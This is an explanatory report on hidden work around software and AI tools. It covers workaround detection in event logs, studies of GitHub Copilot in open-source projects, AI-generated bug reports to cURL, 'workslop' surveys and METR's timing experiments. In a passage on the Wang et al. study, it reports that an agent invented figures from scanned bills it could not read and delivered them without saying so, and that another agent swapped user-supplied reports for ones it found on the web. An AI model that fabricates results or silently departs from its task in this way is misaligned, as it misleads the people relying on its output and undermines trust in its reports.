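Across both companies, 21 patterns produced something to investigate, and staff confirmed workarounds for eight of them. Because the table counts patterns rather than orders, these figures don't give the chance that any one flagged order involves a workaround. A pattern that leads to a real workaround can also flag many innocent orders. If a pattern found nothing, there may have been no such workaround, or the log may not have shown it.

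The manufacturer's staff confirmed that they sometimes packaged products early when time or storage space was short. Many of the false alarms were rare but legitimate cases. At the fuel supplier, some orders were confirmed after the goods had arrived, which looked wrong but was an intended exception. Some of the manufacturer's unusual records were test data left in the live system.

Staff and researchers may also disagree about what counts as a workaround. The manufacturer's workers often documented urgent orders only after finishing them. Löhr and colleagues classed the resulting repeated entries as a false alarm, though they acknowledge that the original SWORD research had treated similar late documentation as a workaround. A confirmation rate therefore partly depends on how the people confirming the cases define a workaround.

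Van der Waal and colleagues expected a nurse and a physician in the Utrecht hospital's emergency department each to log that they had seen a patient. They searched for cases in which one person had logged both entries, and found that this was true of all 5,460 cases with both entries. Staff might have been ignoring the procedure, or the procedure might have been different from what the researchers assumed. They couldn't tell which from the log, so they concluded that they needed an expert.

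Interpretation takes time from people who have other work. Löhr and his co-authors found that preparing the data and understanding the special cases took considerable effort. They concluded that finding workarounds would not have justified this effort without side benefits, such as better knowledge of the companies' processes. *Whetting the SWORD* (2024) tries to reduce the burden by training a simple statistical model on cases that an expert has labeled. At one hospital, the model's performance leveled off after only 10 to 15 cases, at an F1 score of about 0.75. This score combines the share of flagged cases that are workarounds with the share of workarounds that the model flags, so 75% on both would give 0.75. A workaround that the expert couldn't recognize from the log would not lower the score.

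### Workarounds that leave no trace

Outmazgin and Soffer considered six types of workaround that earlier interviews and observations had found in organizations, and concluded that two would not appear in a log. In one, an employee splits a large purchase into several small requests, each valid in itself, to stay below the price that requires extra approvals. In the other, staff create a fictitious record to do something the system doesn't support. One college's system, for example, wouldn't schedule an interview without a registration, so a secretary registered applicants who had not yet enrolled and assigned them all to a room that didn't exist. An analyst who knew about the room could count these records, but the log would give no reason to look for it.

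A third type may leave a trace. Staff who expect a manager to approve a purchase may order the goods before the approval arrives, then record every step in the proper sequence afterwards. Outmazgin and Soffer suggest looking for a long delay followed by a burst of entries. A copied wristband doesn't produce this pattern, because the nurse scans it during the normal round.

Most of the patterns can also miss a workaround once it becomes common, because they look for cases that differ from the rest. If nearly every nurse on a ward used copied barcodes, a nurse who walked to each bedside might look unusually slow. Koppel and his co-authors acknowledge that they could have missed workarounds that hospitals had come to regard as best practice. To address this problem, Löhr and his co-authors added a pattern that looks for gradual changes in measures of the whole process, such as how long orders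 take.

Their other new pattern detects workarounds that cause further workarounds. When urgent orders came in, the manufacturer's workers took materials without booking them out. The stock records became unreliable, so staff ordered extra raw materials as a precaution. Urgent orders could also displace the day's planned work and delay regular orders. These effects would appear as higher inventory and slower regular production, but nothing in the records of the urgent orders would explain them. The researchers reconstructed this chain from interviews as well as the data.

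Once someone has identified a workaround and the trace it leaves in a log, the log is a good way to follow it over time, which would take a lot of work by observation. Van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, tracked ten healthcare workarounds this way. Some stayed at a steady rate, while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously, and historical documents helped to link changes to particular incidents. Workers seemed to adopt a workaround when they needed it themselves, not because it had spread from the first person to discover it. Retraining that person would therefore do little if everyone else still faced the same obstacle.

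## GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's open-source projects

The studies of the print shop and the hospital barcode systems had no baseline, so they couldn't show how much work the software added. A baseline is easier to find in open-source software, where the code is public, along with records of who proposed each change, who reviewed it and how often its author revised it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa et al., 2025) used these records to study GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in projects owned by Microsoft. It concluded that Copilot raised the projects' output but left their most experienced developers with more to review and less time to write code.

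GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts most open-source projects, released a preview of Copilot on June 29, 2021. The preview suggested code as programmers typed, and they decided whether to keep each suggestion. It didn't take on whole tasks or open pull requests, so it was not an AI agent.

### Supported and unsupported languages

Xu and colleagues couldn't see who used Copilot, so they relied on GitHub's endorsement of only five programming languages for the preview: Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go. Of the 2,755 projects in their sample, 1,660 were written mainly in one of these. The other 1,095 used languages such as C#, C++ and Java. They chose Microsoft's projects because interviews with its employees suggested that Microsoft and GitHub staff were the preview's main users.

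The researchers collected monthly data for the year before the launch and the year after. For each project, they counted lines of code added, pull requests, and commits, which are saved sets of changes. They measured rework by counting the commits that developers added to a pull request after submitting it, typically because a reviewer had asked for changes.

The researchers also followed 1,699 individual contributors. They ranked them by commits in the year before the launch and called the top quarter "core" and the rest "peripheral". Few of the peripheral contributors can have been beginners, because the researchers appear to have kept only people who had contributed to more than three of the projects.

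### Difference-in-differences

Xu and colleagues estimated the baseline using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that received something new with the change over the same period in a group that didn't. The numbers below are invented.

| Follow-up commits per month | Before launch | After launch | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported languages | 200 | 230 | +15% |
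| Unsupported languages | 100 | 110 | +10% |

If the supported projects had grown by 10%, like the others, they would have reached 220 commits. They reached 230, so the estimated effect of Copilot is 10 commits, or 4.5% of 220. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole increase of 30 commits to Copilot.

Xu and colleagues used natural logarithms, in which a rise of 15% is 0.140 and a rise of 10% is 0.095. The difference, rounded only at the end, is 0.044, and e^0.044 − 1 is again 4.5%. The coefficients in their results are differences of this kind.

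The method assumes that without Copilot the two groups would have changed at the same rate. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the launch. Rework followed roughly the same trend in both groups before the launch, with no statistically significant divergence in any month.

### Who wrote more and who reviewed more

Compared with the baseline, projects in supported languages added 17.7% more lines of code and received 4.3% more pull requests. Rework rose by 2.4% with the number of pull requests held constant. The results for individuals varied with how active they had been before the launch.

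| Contributors, by earlier commits | Commits | Pull requests submitted | Reviews done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Highest quarter (core) | −19.3% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

A project's output can rise while its experts have less time for their own changes. Suppose a maintainer has 40 hours a month. She takes one hour to review a pull request and four to write a change herself. Other people submit 20 pull requests a month, all good enough to accept, so she reviews for 20 hours and writes five changes, and the project gains 25 changes in total. If a coding assistant then helps the others submit 28, she has 12 hours left and writes three changes, and the project gains 31.

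The project's output has risen by 24% and hers has fallen by 40%. A manager who counted only the project's total changes would miss the drop in hers. The project is better off only if the eight extra changes are worth more than the two she didn't write. They may not be if she is the only person who understands the most difficult code.

### Checking the figures

The 19% fall in core contributors' commits is calculated from two coefficients. The change for peripheral contributors is 0.142, and the additional change for core contributors is −0.357. Their sum is −0.215, which is a fall of 19.3% because e^−0.215 is 0.807. Relative to peripheral contributors, core contributors' commits fell by 30%, because e^−0.357 is 0.70. The paper's text gives this relative fall as 42.9%, which comes from leaving out the minus sign.

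The evidence for more reviewing is weaker. The estimated rise is 6.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.9% to a rise of 14.4%. The p-value is 0.086, so if Copilot had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 9% of the time. The result is not significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence that core contributors spread their reviewing over more projects is firmer, with an estimated rise of 5.4% and a p-value of 0.006.

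Xu and colleagues also convert their results into yearly totals. Before Copilot, an average core contributor made 976 commits, submitted 160 pull requests and reviewed 166. They calculate that afterwards the contributor made 164 fewer commits, submitted 9 fewer pull requests and reviewed about 10 more. The drop in submitted pull requests conflicts with their own estimate, which is a statistically insignificant rise.

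The other two figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewing crowded out coding. Ten extra reviews a year is less than one a month, and each would have had to displace 16 commits. Reviews may have taken much longer than before, but the researchers did not time them. Core contributors may also have put more code into each commit, since they submitted at least as many pull requests as before.

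### Did Copilot cause the changes?

Much of the fall in core contributors' commits could come from how the researchers selected that group. People who had an unusually busy year before the launch were more likely to be in the top quarter, and also more likely to slow down the next year with or without Copilot. People who had a quiet year would tend to do more afterward. This effect, called regression to the mean, could by itself produce the pattern in the commits column.

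The equation in the paper compares core contributors in supported languages with all contributors in unsupported ones. Comparing them with only the core contributors in unsupported languages would largely remove the problem. The problem doesn't explain the rise in reviewing, because the researchers didn't rank people by how much they reviewed.

A project's main language is also an imperfect measure of Copilot use. On its product page for the preview, GitHub listed Java among the languages Copilot handled especially well and said it understood dozens of others, but Xu and colleagues put Java in the group without Copilot. Access may also have been wider than they believed, since ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* reports that 1.2 million developers took part in the preview. If programmers in the comparison group used Copilot, the study probably underestimates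 its effects.

Other changes could have raised or lowered the estimates. Programmers use different languages for different kinds of software, and many JavaScript and TypeScript projects are for the web. If Microsoft had hired more web developers in early 2022, or introduced stricter checks on web projects, rework would have risen in the supported languages even without Copilot. A repeat of the analysis on projects matched by their earlier activity gave a similar result, with 1.9% more rework. Matching can't rule out a later change that affected only some languages.

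The increase in rework was small and uncertain for the first few months and became statistically significant only about six months after the launch. Slow adoption of the tool could explain the delay, but so could some other change that winter.

### Rework and technical debt

Xu and colleagues interpret the extra rework as a sign of technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now but make software harder to maintain later. But they counted corrections that contributors made before a maintainer merged the change, so a correction may mean that reviewers kept a shortcut out of the project. The measure doesn't count shortcuts that reviewers missed, which would be technical debt.

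In the accounting from the first section, revision before merging counts as supervision (V), not hidden rework (R). It still adds downstream work when reviewers have to spend time on it and someone else gets credit for the change.

The increase may also reflect larger pull requests. Lines of code rose by 17.7% and pull requests by only 4.3%, so the average pull request probably contained about 13% more code. Follow-up commits rose by 2.4%, so rework per line may have fallen.

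Even the 2.4% is approximate. Many projects had no rework in a given month, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms. On that scale, a project that goes from no follow-up commits to one increases by 0.69. The researchers would have found the same average increase of 0.024 if one in 29 such projects had gained a single follow-up commit each month.

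### Two studies with better data on use

*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) uses GitHub's own records of Copilot use instead of programming language as a proxy. It compares projects whose developers used Copilot with similar projects where nobody did, from January 2021 to December 2022. With Copilot, projects merged 5.9% more pull requests, but they took 8% longer to merge and attracted 6.5% more comments.

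Core developers did more reviews in this study too, but they also wrote more code, and their share of merged pull requests rose by 5.4 percentage points. Song and colleagues identified core developers by their role in the project, so regression to the mean is less of a concern. They found no change in bug reports per merged pull request, though their data ended 18 months after the preview began and some defects take longer to surface. The two studies reasonably support the claim that experts reviewed more, but not that they coded less.

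*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) examined how maintainers' work changed when they themselves got Copilot. After the preview, GitHub gave it free to maintainers whose projects passed a cutoff in a secret ranking. The study compared maintainers just on either side of the cutoff, who should otherwise have been similar. Those with free access did more coding and less project management, which included reviewing, as a share of their activity.

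This finding doesn't contradict the other studies, because the share of time a maintainer spends reviewing can fall while the number of reviews rises. It suggests that maintainers can recover some time by using the assistant themselves. GitHub helped fund the research, and two of its authors worked for GitHub or Microsoft.

### Reviewing since agents arrived

Agents can now write a whole change and submit it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's June 2026 figure of more than 17 million pull requests opened by agents each month. It also cites data on 22,000 developers collected by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work. The median time a pull request spent in review was 441.5% longer when organizations used AI most than when they used it least. Pull requests may spend much of that time waiting rather than being read.

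Faros also found a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without any review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of a human review. Skipping review reduces the experts' load at first, but may add to it later if an unreviewed change breaks something.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests to 294 popular projects in 2025 with a prediction based on the trend in 2023 and 2024. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than predicted, or about 520 extra a week in total and fewer than two per project. The share merged was 1.1% lower than predicted overall, and 18% lower for people who contributed to a project only once.

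These one-time contributors account for only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests, so most of the additional reviewing came from repeat contributors' pull requests. The study had no comparison group, so its estimates include the effects of everything else that changed in 2025. It also excluded accounts marked as bots.

The load is also uneven across projects. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 leading projects for pull requests that maintainers had labeled or retitled as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 335 in July 2026. But the total was only 1,786, from 76 projects, and two of those projects accounted for 42%. The search missed bad changes that maintainers closed without labeling or retitling them this way, so the true number is higher.

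### cURL's bug bounty

None of these studies measured how many hours reviewers spent, but the maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, have described how long they take to assess reports of security flaws. In September 2025, the project's bug bounty, which paid people for finding such flaws, was receiving three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* by cURL's lead developer (Stenberg, 2025). Seven experienced maintainers handled the reports. Assessing one took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one person.

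Many of the reports described flaws that an AI model had made up. According to Afroz and colleagues, the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. Submitters could produce a report in minutes and might be paid for it, while maintainers had to disprove each false one. cURL ended its bug bounty on February 1, 2026.

The false reports nearly stopped, but the workload grew. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and 15–16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities. At the earlier rate, with 5% valid, the team would have found a real vulnerability about every six weeks. It was now finding about one a week. A measure of report quality would have shown a great improvement while the maintainers' load doubled. In slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg added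 that better reports take longer to assess and rarely include a fix.

False reports waste maintainers' time, but work on real ones makes cURL safer for its users by fixing flaws that were already in the code and that attackers with the same tools could have found. Only a few people do this work, however. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described all the key maintainers as overloaded and announced that less serious reports would become public so that more people could help.

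On November 5, an Anthropic scanning service that cURL had joined sent an automated email. It listed 45 possible vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low severity, and 23 ordinary bugs. Thirteen days later, the team had not yet analyzed the ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

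## Workers' reports of poor AI output, and timed experiments

The GitHub studies counted reviews but didn't time them. An inexpensive way to estimate that time is to ask workers how much they spent. In August and September 2025, BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed American office workers about "workslop", their name for AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't help the person who receives it. The survey led to a widely repeated estimate that workslop costs a company of 10,000 people $9 million a year, but by the researchers' own figures, AI added less than a fifth of that.

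### What the respondents reported

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* gives the sample as 1,004 full-time desk workers in its text but 1,150 in a footnote to its chart. Forty percent believed they had received workslop in the past month. They estimated that they spent an average of 1 hour 51 minutes dealing with each instance. Managers were more likely to have received it (54%) than staff who managed nobody (38.5%).

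According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), the researchers gave respondents a definition rather than the term. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* defines workslop as AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance. Respondents therefore had to judge both whether a colleague had used AI and whether the result was poor. People can write empty reports without AI, and a recipient may wrongly blame AI for one. Without a comparable rate for poor work that colleagues wrote themselves, we can't tell from the 40% whether bad work has become more common.

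Axios reported that 18% of AI users admit to sending workslop, while BetterUp reported that 53% of employees thought at least some of the work they sent might qualify. BetterUp's measure is much broader, since a single weak email would be enough to count.

BetterUp's page recommends a "Pilot mindset" toward AI and ends by inviting readers to request a demo of its coaching platform, so the company had a reason to choose the largest cost it could defend. Its partnership with a university lab gives some reassurance about how the researchers ran the survey, but doesn't establish what the dollar figure means.

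### Reconstructing the $9 million

The researchers calculated a cost of $186 a month from the time respondents reported and the salaries they gave, according to Fortune (2025). BetterUp calls this a monthly cost per employee. But if each of 10,000 employees cost $186 a month, the yearly total would be $22.3 million. ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* mentions the missing step, which is that the estimate applies only to the 41% of staff thought to receive workslop:

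**10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12 = $9.15 million**

So $186 is the monthly cost for each recipient. Averaged over everyone in the company, it is about $76.

*Workslop*, a 2026 preprint by Alex Liebscher of BetterUp and colleagues, estimates that recipients spend 3.4 hours a month dealing with workslop. At 1 hour 51 minutes per incident, that is just under two incidents, and a monthly cost of $186 would imply pay of about $55 an hour. BetterUp also reports that workers judged 15.4% of the work they received to be workslop. Two incidents a month would then mean that they received only about a dozen pieces of work, which is low for anyone who uses email. Respondents probably interpreted workslop more broadly for one question than for the other.

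The larger problem is that the $9 million figure includes time recipients would have spent even without AI. In Jacobs, *Stop the workslop*, Liebscher says that an incident takes about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. Recipients would therefore have spent about 91 of the 111 minutes anyway. In the notation of the first section, R is 111 minutes and R₀ is 91, and only the difference of 20 minutes, or 18% of the time behind the figure, counts against AI.

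The calculation should also include the sender's time. The table is based on the assumption that the sender's and recipient's time cost the same per hour. The savings in its last two rows are invented.

| What the calculation includes | Net minutes per incident | Yearly cost for 10,000 staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the recipient's time | 111 | $9.15 million |
| Only the recipient's added time | 20 | $1.65 million |
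| Added time, if the sender saved 20 minutes | 0 | $0 |
| Added time, if the sender saved an hour | −40 | A gain of $3.3 million |

BetterUp words the comparison slightly differently, as 20 minutes longer than if the sender "had done the work themselves". This could mean that the sender would have needed 91 minutes for the job and the recipient spent 111. The comparison would then already include the sender's saving, so the last two rows wouldn't apply. The company would still lose only about 20 minutes, plus any time the sender spent prompting the AI, but the recipient would lose nearly two hours that would otherwise have been free. The company's total loss can therefore be small even when a lot of work has shifted from one employee to another.

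The 20 minutes is also the difference between two guesses, one of them about a situation that never happened. Annoyed recipients may not guess either time accurately. If respondents overestimated the 111 minutes by 20, there was no added time, but if they overestimated the 91 minutes by 20, the added time was 40 minutes.

Even if the 20 minutes is exactly right, $1.65 million doesn't measure the effect of AI on the company, because the researchers asked only about bad incidents. A clear AI-assisted memo that took its reader less time than usual would have a negative R − R₀, but it wouldn't be included in the sum. The figure also leaves out harm that can't be converted into hours. Among people who had received workslop, 42% saw the sender as less trustworthy, and nearly a third were less willing to work with that person again.

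### Later surveys

The 2026 preprint reports that 38% of 962 desk workers had received workslop and 52.7% had sent some. Business Report's *The rise of ‘workslop’* describes another article from the group, which cites 1,150 workers and a rate of 41%. These may all be versions of one dataset with different exclusions, so their agreement shouldn't count as replication. In the preprint, workers were more likely to send workslop if they trusted AI highly, had little say over whether to use it, or worked where the organization encouraged its use and people didn't feel safe speaking up.

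In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked 1,534 Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the coded answers, 187 (18.9%) described AI use that moved work onto the recipient, who had to check claims, cut through padding or redo the work. One respondent complained of colleagues who answer a question by pasting it into a chatbot, and asked them to "assume I've already asked the AI". Another said a coworker had used AI to summarize a document the respondent had written, then asked the respondent whether the summary was right.

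The 18.9% isn't a prevalence rate, because someone who had received dozens of such documents might have written about confidentiality instead, and someone who had received none might have described the practice as bad in principle. But many respondents raised the idea of shifted work without prompting from Choudhuri and colleagues. Microsoft sells AI tools, so its commercial interest is also the opposite of BetterUp's. The two groups' sets of evidence make it hard to doubt that the experience is common, though neither set shows how many hours workers lose to it.

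Unchecked AI output can reach colleagues. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* cites a global survey in which 66% of employees who used AI had relied on its output without evaluating it.

Software companies have mostly asked users about correcting AI output for themselves:

- Workday's survey of 3,200 business leaders found that 85% of employees saved between one and seven hours a week, with nearly 40% of the saving lost to rework, according to The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week*.
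- In Zapier's survey of more than 1,100 users, 58% spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output, yet 92% said that AI made them more productive, as Tech Newsday's *Workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week fixing “AI workslop”* (2026) reports.
- Glean's British survey put the saving at 12 hours a week and the time lost to "bot sitting" at 6.3, according to UC Today's *Report Finds AI Is Saving Workers 12 Hours a Week* (2026).
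- OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at 100 organizations, who reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to Allwork.Space's *OpenAI Says AI Is Saving Workers An Hour A Day* (2025).

All four companies sell AI products. Their respondents report that users still save time overall after correcting the output, more than five hours a week in Glean's case. Users make most of these corrections before a colleague sees the work, so the time counts toward V, the cost of supervision. A user can report a large net saving without knowing that someone else spent an afternoon dealing with the finished document.

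### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Self-reports are a problem partly because people misjudge how much time AI saves them. To test this, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

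Each developer listed real bugs and features that needed work, then forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit generative AI. Developers could use any AI tool, or none, on the tasks that allowed it. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported the time they spent on each task, including time spent on changes after another developer had reviewed the work.

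Fixing the tasks in advance avoids a weakness of counting pull requests or lines of code. AI might lead a developer to split one change into three or write longer code, which would raise the count without adding anything to the project. Random assignment provides a baseline because tasks in the two conditions should be equally difficult on average. Becker and colleagues also used the developers' forecasts to adjust for the remaining chance differences in difficulty.

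The effect is the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus one. It came to +19%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 when the developer could use it. Beforehand, developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics specialists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning specialists had predicted 38%.

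The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, which barely excludes zero. With 16 developers, the true effect could have been negligible or twice the estimate. The developers' belief in a 20% speedup is far outside the interval, so METR's evidence that they misjudged the effect is stronger than its evidence about the size of the slowdown.

The developers also reported the minutes themselves, but they were recalling how long a task had just taken. To say how much time AI saved, they had to imagine doing the task without it. The workslop respondents had to do the same to arrive at their 20 minutes.

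Work may also seem faster when it feels easier. In the laboratory study *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), 62 people programmed with AI and 14 without it. Those without it reported more effort, frustration and time pressure. The AI group also completed more of every subtask within the 25-minute limit, so the impression of better performance was correct in that setting.

AI generally speeds up short, self-contained tasks. Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found speedups of 56% and 21%. The 56% speedup was for writing a basic web server, a program with many public examples. METR's developers were changing projects that averaged more than a million lines of code and had demanding standards, and they knew these projects far better than the AI did. The researchers said their result didn't show that AI is useless elsewhere, or rule out that better models would speed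 up the same developers.

### The control group that didn't want to be one

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) published the results in February and called them an unreliable signal. In the table, a negative number means developers finished sooner when they could use AI.

| Experiment and developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
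| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. Taken alone, the results for the returning developers are compatible with anything from a large time saving to a small loss. METR nevertheless thinks that AI probably sped these developers up by early 2026, and that the true effect is larger than the estimates in the table.

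METR's main reason is that people increasingly refused to work without AI. Some wouldn't join a study in which they might have to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so refusing meant giving up less money. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One compared giving up AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Another avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

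In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a reduction of 64%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the experiment finds no effect. Random assignment works perfectly on the remaining eight tasks, but the result is badly wrong for the developer's job as a whole.

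The tasks that METR did receive had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to that condition. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while waiting. The quality of the finished work also sometimes differed between conditions, so the times with and without AI were not always for comparable work.

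A baseline can therefore disappear as a tool becomes popular. At the print shop, nobody had measured the work before the software arrived. METR had a sound method for creating a baseline, but lost the baseline because participants valued the tool too much to give it up. Their reluctance is some evidence that AI helps, but the first experiment showed that developers can be wrong about whether it does. Any organization that wants a comparison group working without AI will have to plan for the same reluctance.

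METR has returned to surveys, with more careful questions. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May 2026, the median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median estimate was that AI made it 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the wording. The gap makes sense if people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but isn't very important.

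Respondents also estimated that by March 2025, when METR's first experiment was under way, AI had already raised the value of their work by 1.3 times. The survey and the experiment covered different people doing different jobs, so the results could both be right. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first experiment. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts could easily be overrepresented.

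*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (October 2026), a small industrial comparison, suggests that newer agents don't guarantee a saving. Developers who were new to agents worked with and without one on two separate days. They did as well or better with the agent on both days for only one task, which involved highly repetitive code. By the second day, the agent-assisted code was closer to the unassisted code in quality and readability, but it still worked less well. The researchers expect productivity to change with training, so the results may mainly reflect developers still learning to use an agent.

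### Agents that finish in an eighth of the time

METR timed people who were allowed to use AI. Wang, Shao and colleagues also timed agents working alone in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (October 2025). They chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or making a company web page. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all, and ran four agent setups on the same tasks. A program recorded every click and keystroke along with screenshots, and the researchers used a language model to group these into meaningful steps.

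On tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two agent setups whose costs the researchers could estimate cost $0.94 and $2.39. But the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the freelancers'. The agents ran on models that are now well out of date, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents.

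How the agents failed still matters for hidden work. One agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the bills, so it invented plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. Another struggled to read company reports that the user had supplied, and searched the web for other reports instead. The researchers detected such failures because they had written programs to check the results at several stages. An office that asked only for a completed spreadsheet would have received one containing invented numbers.

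Whether a fast, cheap agent saves time then depends on how long it takes to check. Let *T* be the time a person needs to do the task, *p* the chance that the agent gets it right, and *c* the time a person needs to check the result. If the person catches every failure and redoes it from scratch, the average human time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*. This is less than *T* only if

**c < pT**

For the agent to save time on a 100-minute task that it gets right half the time, checking must take less than 50 minutes. The agent's speed doesn't affect this limit if the person can do something else while it runs. With the scanned bills, the only reliable check is to read each bill and compare the figures, which takes nearly as long as entering them. If nobody checks, whoever later relies on the spreadsheet has to deal with any errors.

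Wang and colleagues let freelancers choose their own tools, so they could also compare those who used AI with those who didn't. Freelancers who used AI for a particular step, such as finding ideas for a logo, worked 24.3% faster, but those who handed it the whole task worked 17.7% slower because they spent their time reviewing and debugging the result.

That second figure fits METR's first experiment well, but it comes from very few people. About a quarter of the 48 human recordings involved AI, and three quarters of those used it for single steps, which leaves about three recordings of someone automating a whole task. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and the researchers suggest that those who relied on it for everything may have been less expert. They might therefore have been slower without it too. The recordings show where the extra time went, but they can't establish that automation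 slows people down in general.

The researchers split one data analysis task between a person and an agent that had failed it alone because it couldn't navigate the folders. The person collected the files, the agent did the analysis, and the result was correct in 68.7% less time than a person needed alone. This is a single demonstration, but it suggests that some of the time lost to automation comes from giving agents the wrong steps.

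### Whose time the experiments counted

METR counted the developer's time, including time spent responding to a review, but not the reviewer's time. For example, a change might take a developer 100 minutes to write and a reviewer 20 minutes to check. With an agent, the developer finishes in 80 minutes, but the reviewer needs 45 because the code is longer and less familiar. An experiment that timed only the developer would show a 20% speedup, even though the total time rose from 120 minutes to 125.

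The reviewer's time could also fall. Some of METR's developers said that how much documentation and testing they produced depended on whether they could use AI, and thorough tests can make a change easier to review. METR's estimates don't show which effect is larger. In the workflow comparison, every agent produced a web page that worked only on a laptop, but the freelancers had no colleagues, so nobody downstream had to deal with the problem.

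*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that most people in a large 2025 industry survey felt more productive, while Faros's records of the same developers' work showed that review times, including waiting, rose steeply. A proper test of the effect on both authors and reviewers would randomize the tasks, as METR did, and time both groups. METR has since studied the reviewer's side differently, by asking maintainers whether they would accept agents' code that had passed its tests.

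## Code that passes its tests but is refused by maintainers

Automated tests are the usual success criterion for a coding agent. METR asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review agents' code that had passed such tests, and the maintainers rejected more than half of it. They also rejected about a third of the human-written code that their projects had already merged.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a change

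The tests came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, two sets of tests determine whether the agent's change succeeds. "Fail-to-pass" tests failed because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed. "Pass-to-pass" tests passed before the change and should still pass afterwards.

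A computer can run these tests without a reviewer, so grading another model takes little work. But the fail-to-pass tests came with the original human fix, so they check what that programmer thought to check. They don't check whether the new code is readable or duplicates existing code in the project.

*Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measures the coding ability of the best models, partly because of contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the solutions during training. METR instead asked how much work is left for someone else if an agent passes the tests.

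### Eighteen tasks and no finished changes

METR first tried to answer this in its August 2025 *Research Update*. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from METR's first timing experiment, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. METR then ran the tests that the human developer had written for each task, which the agent hadn't seen.

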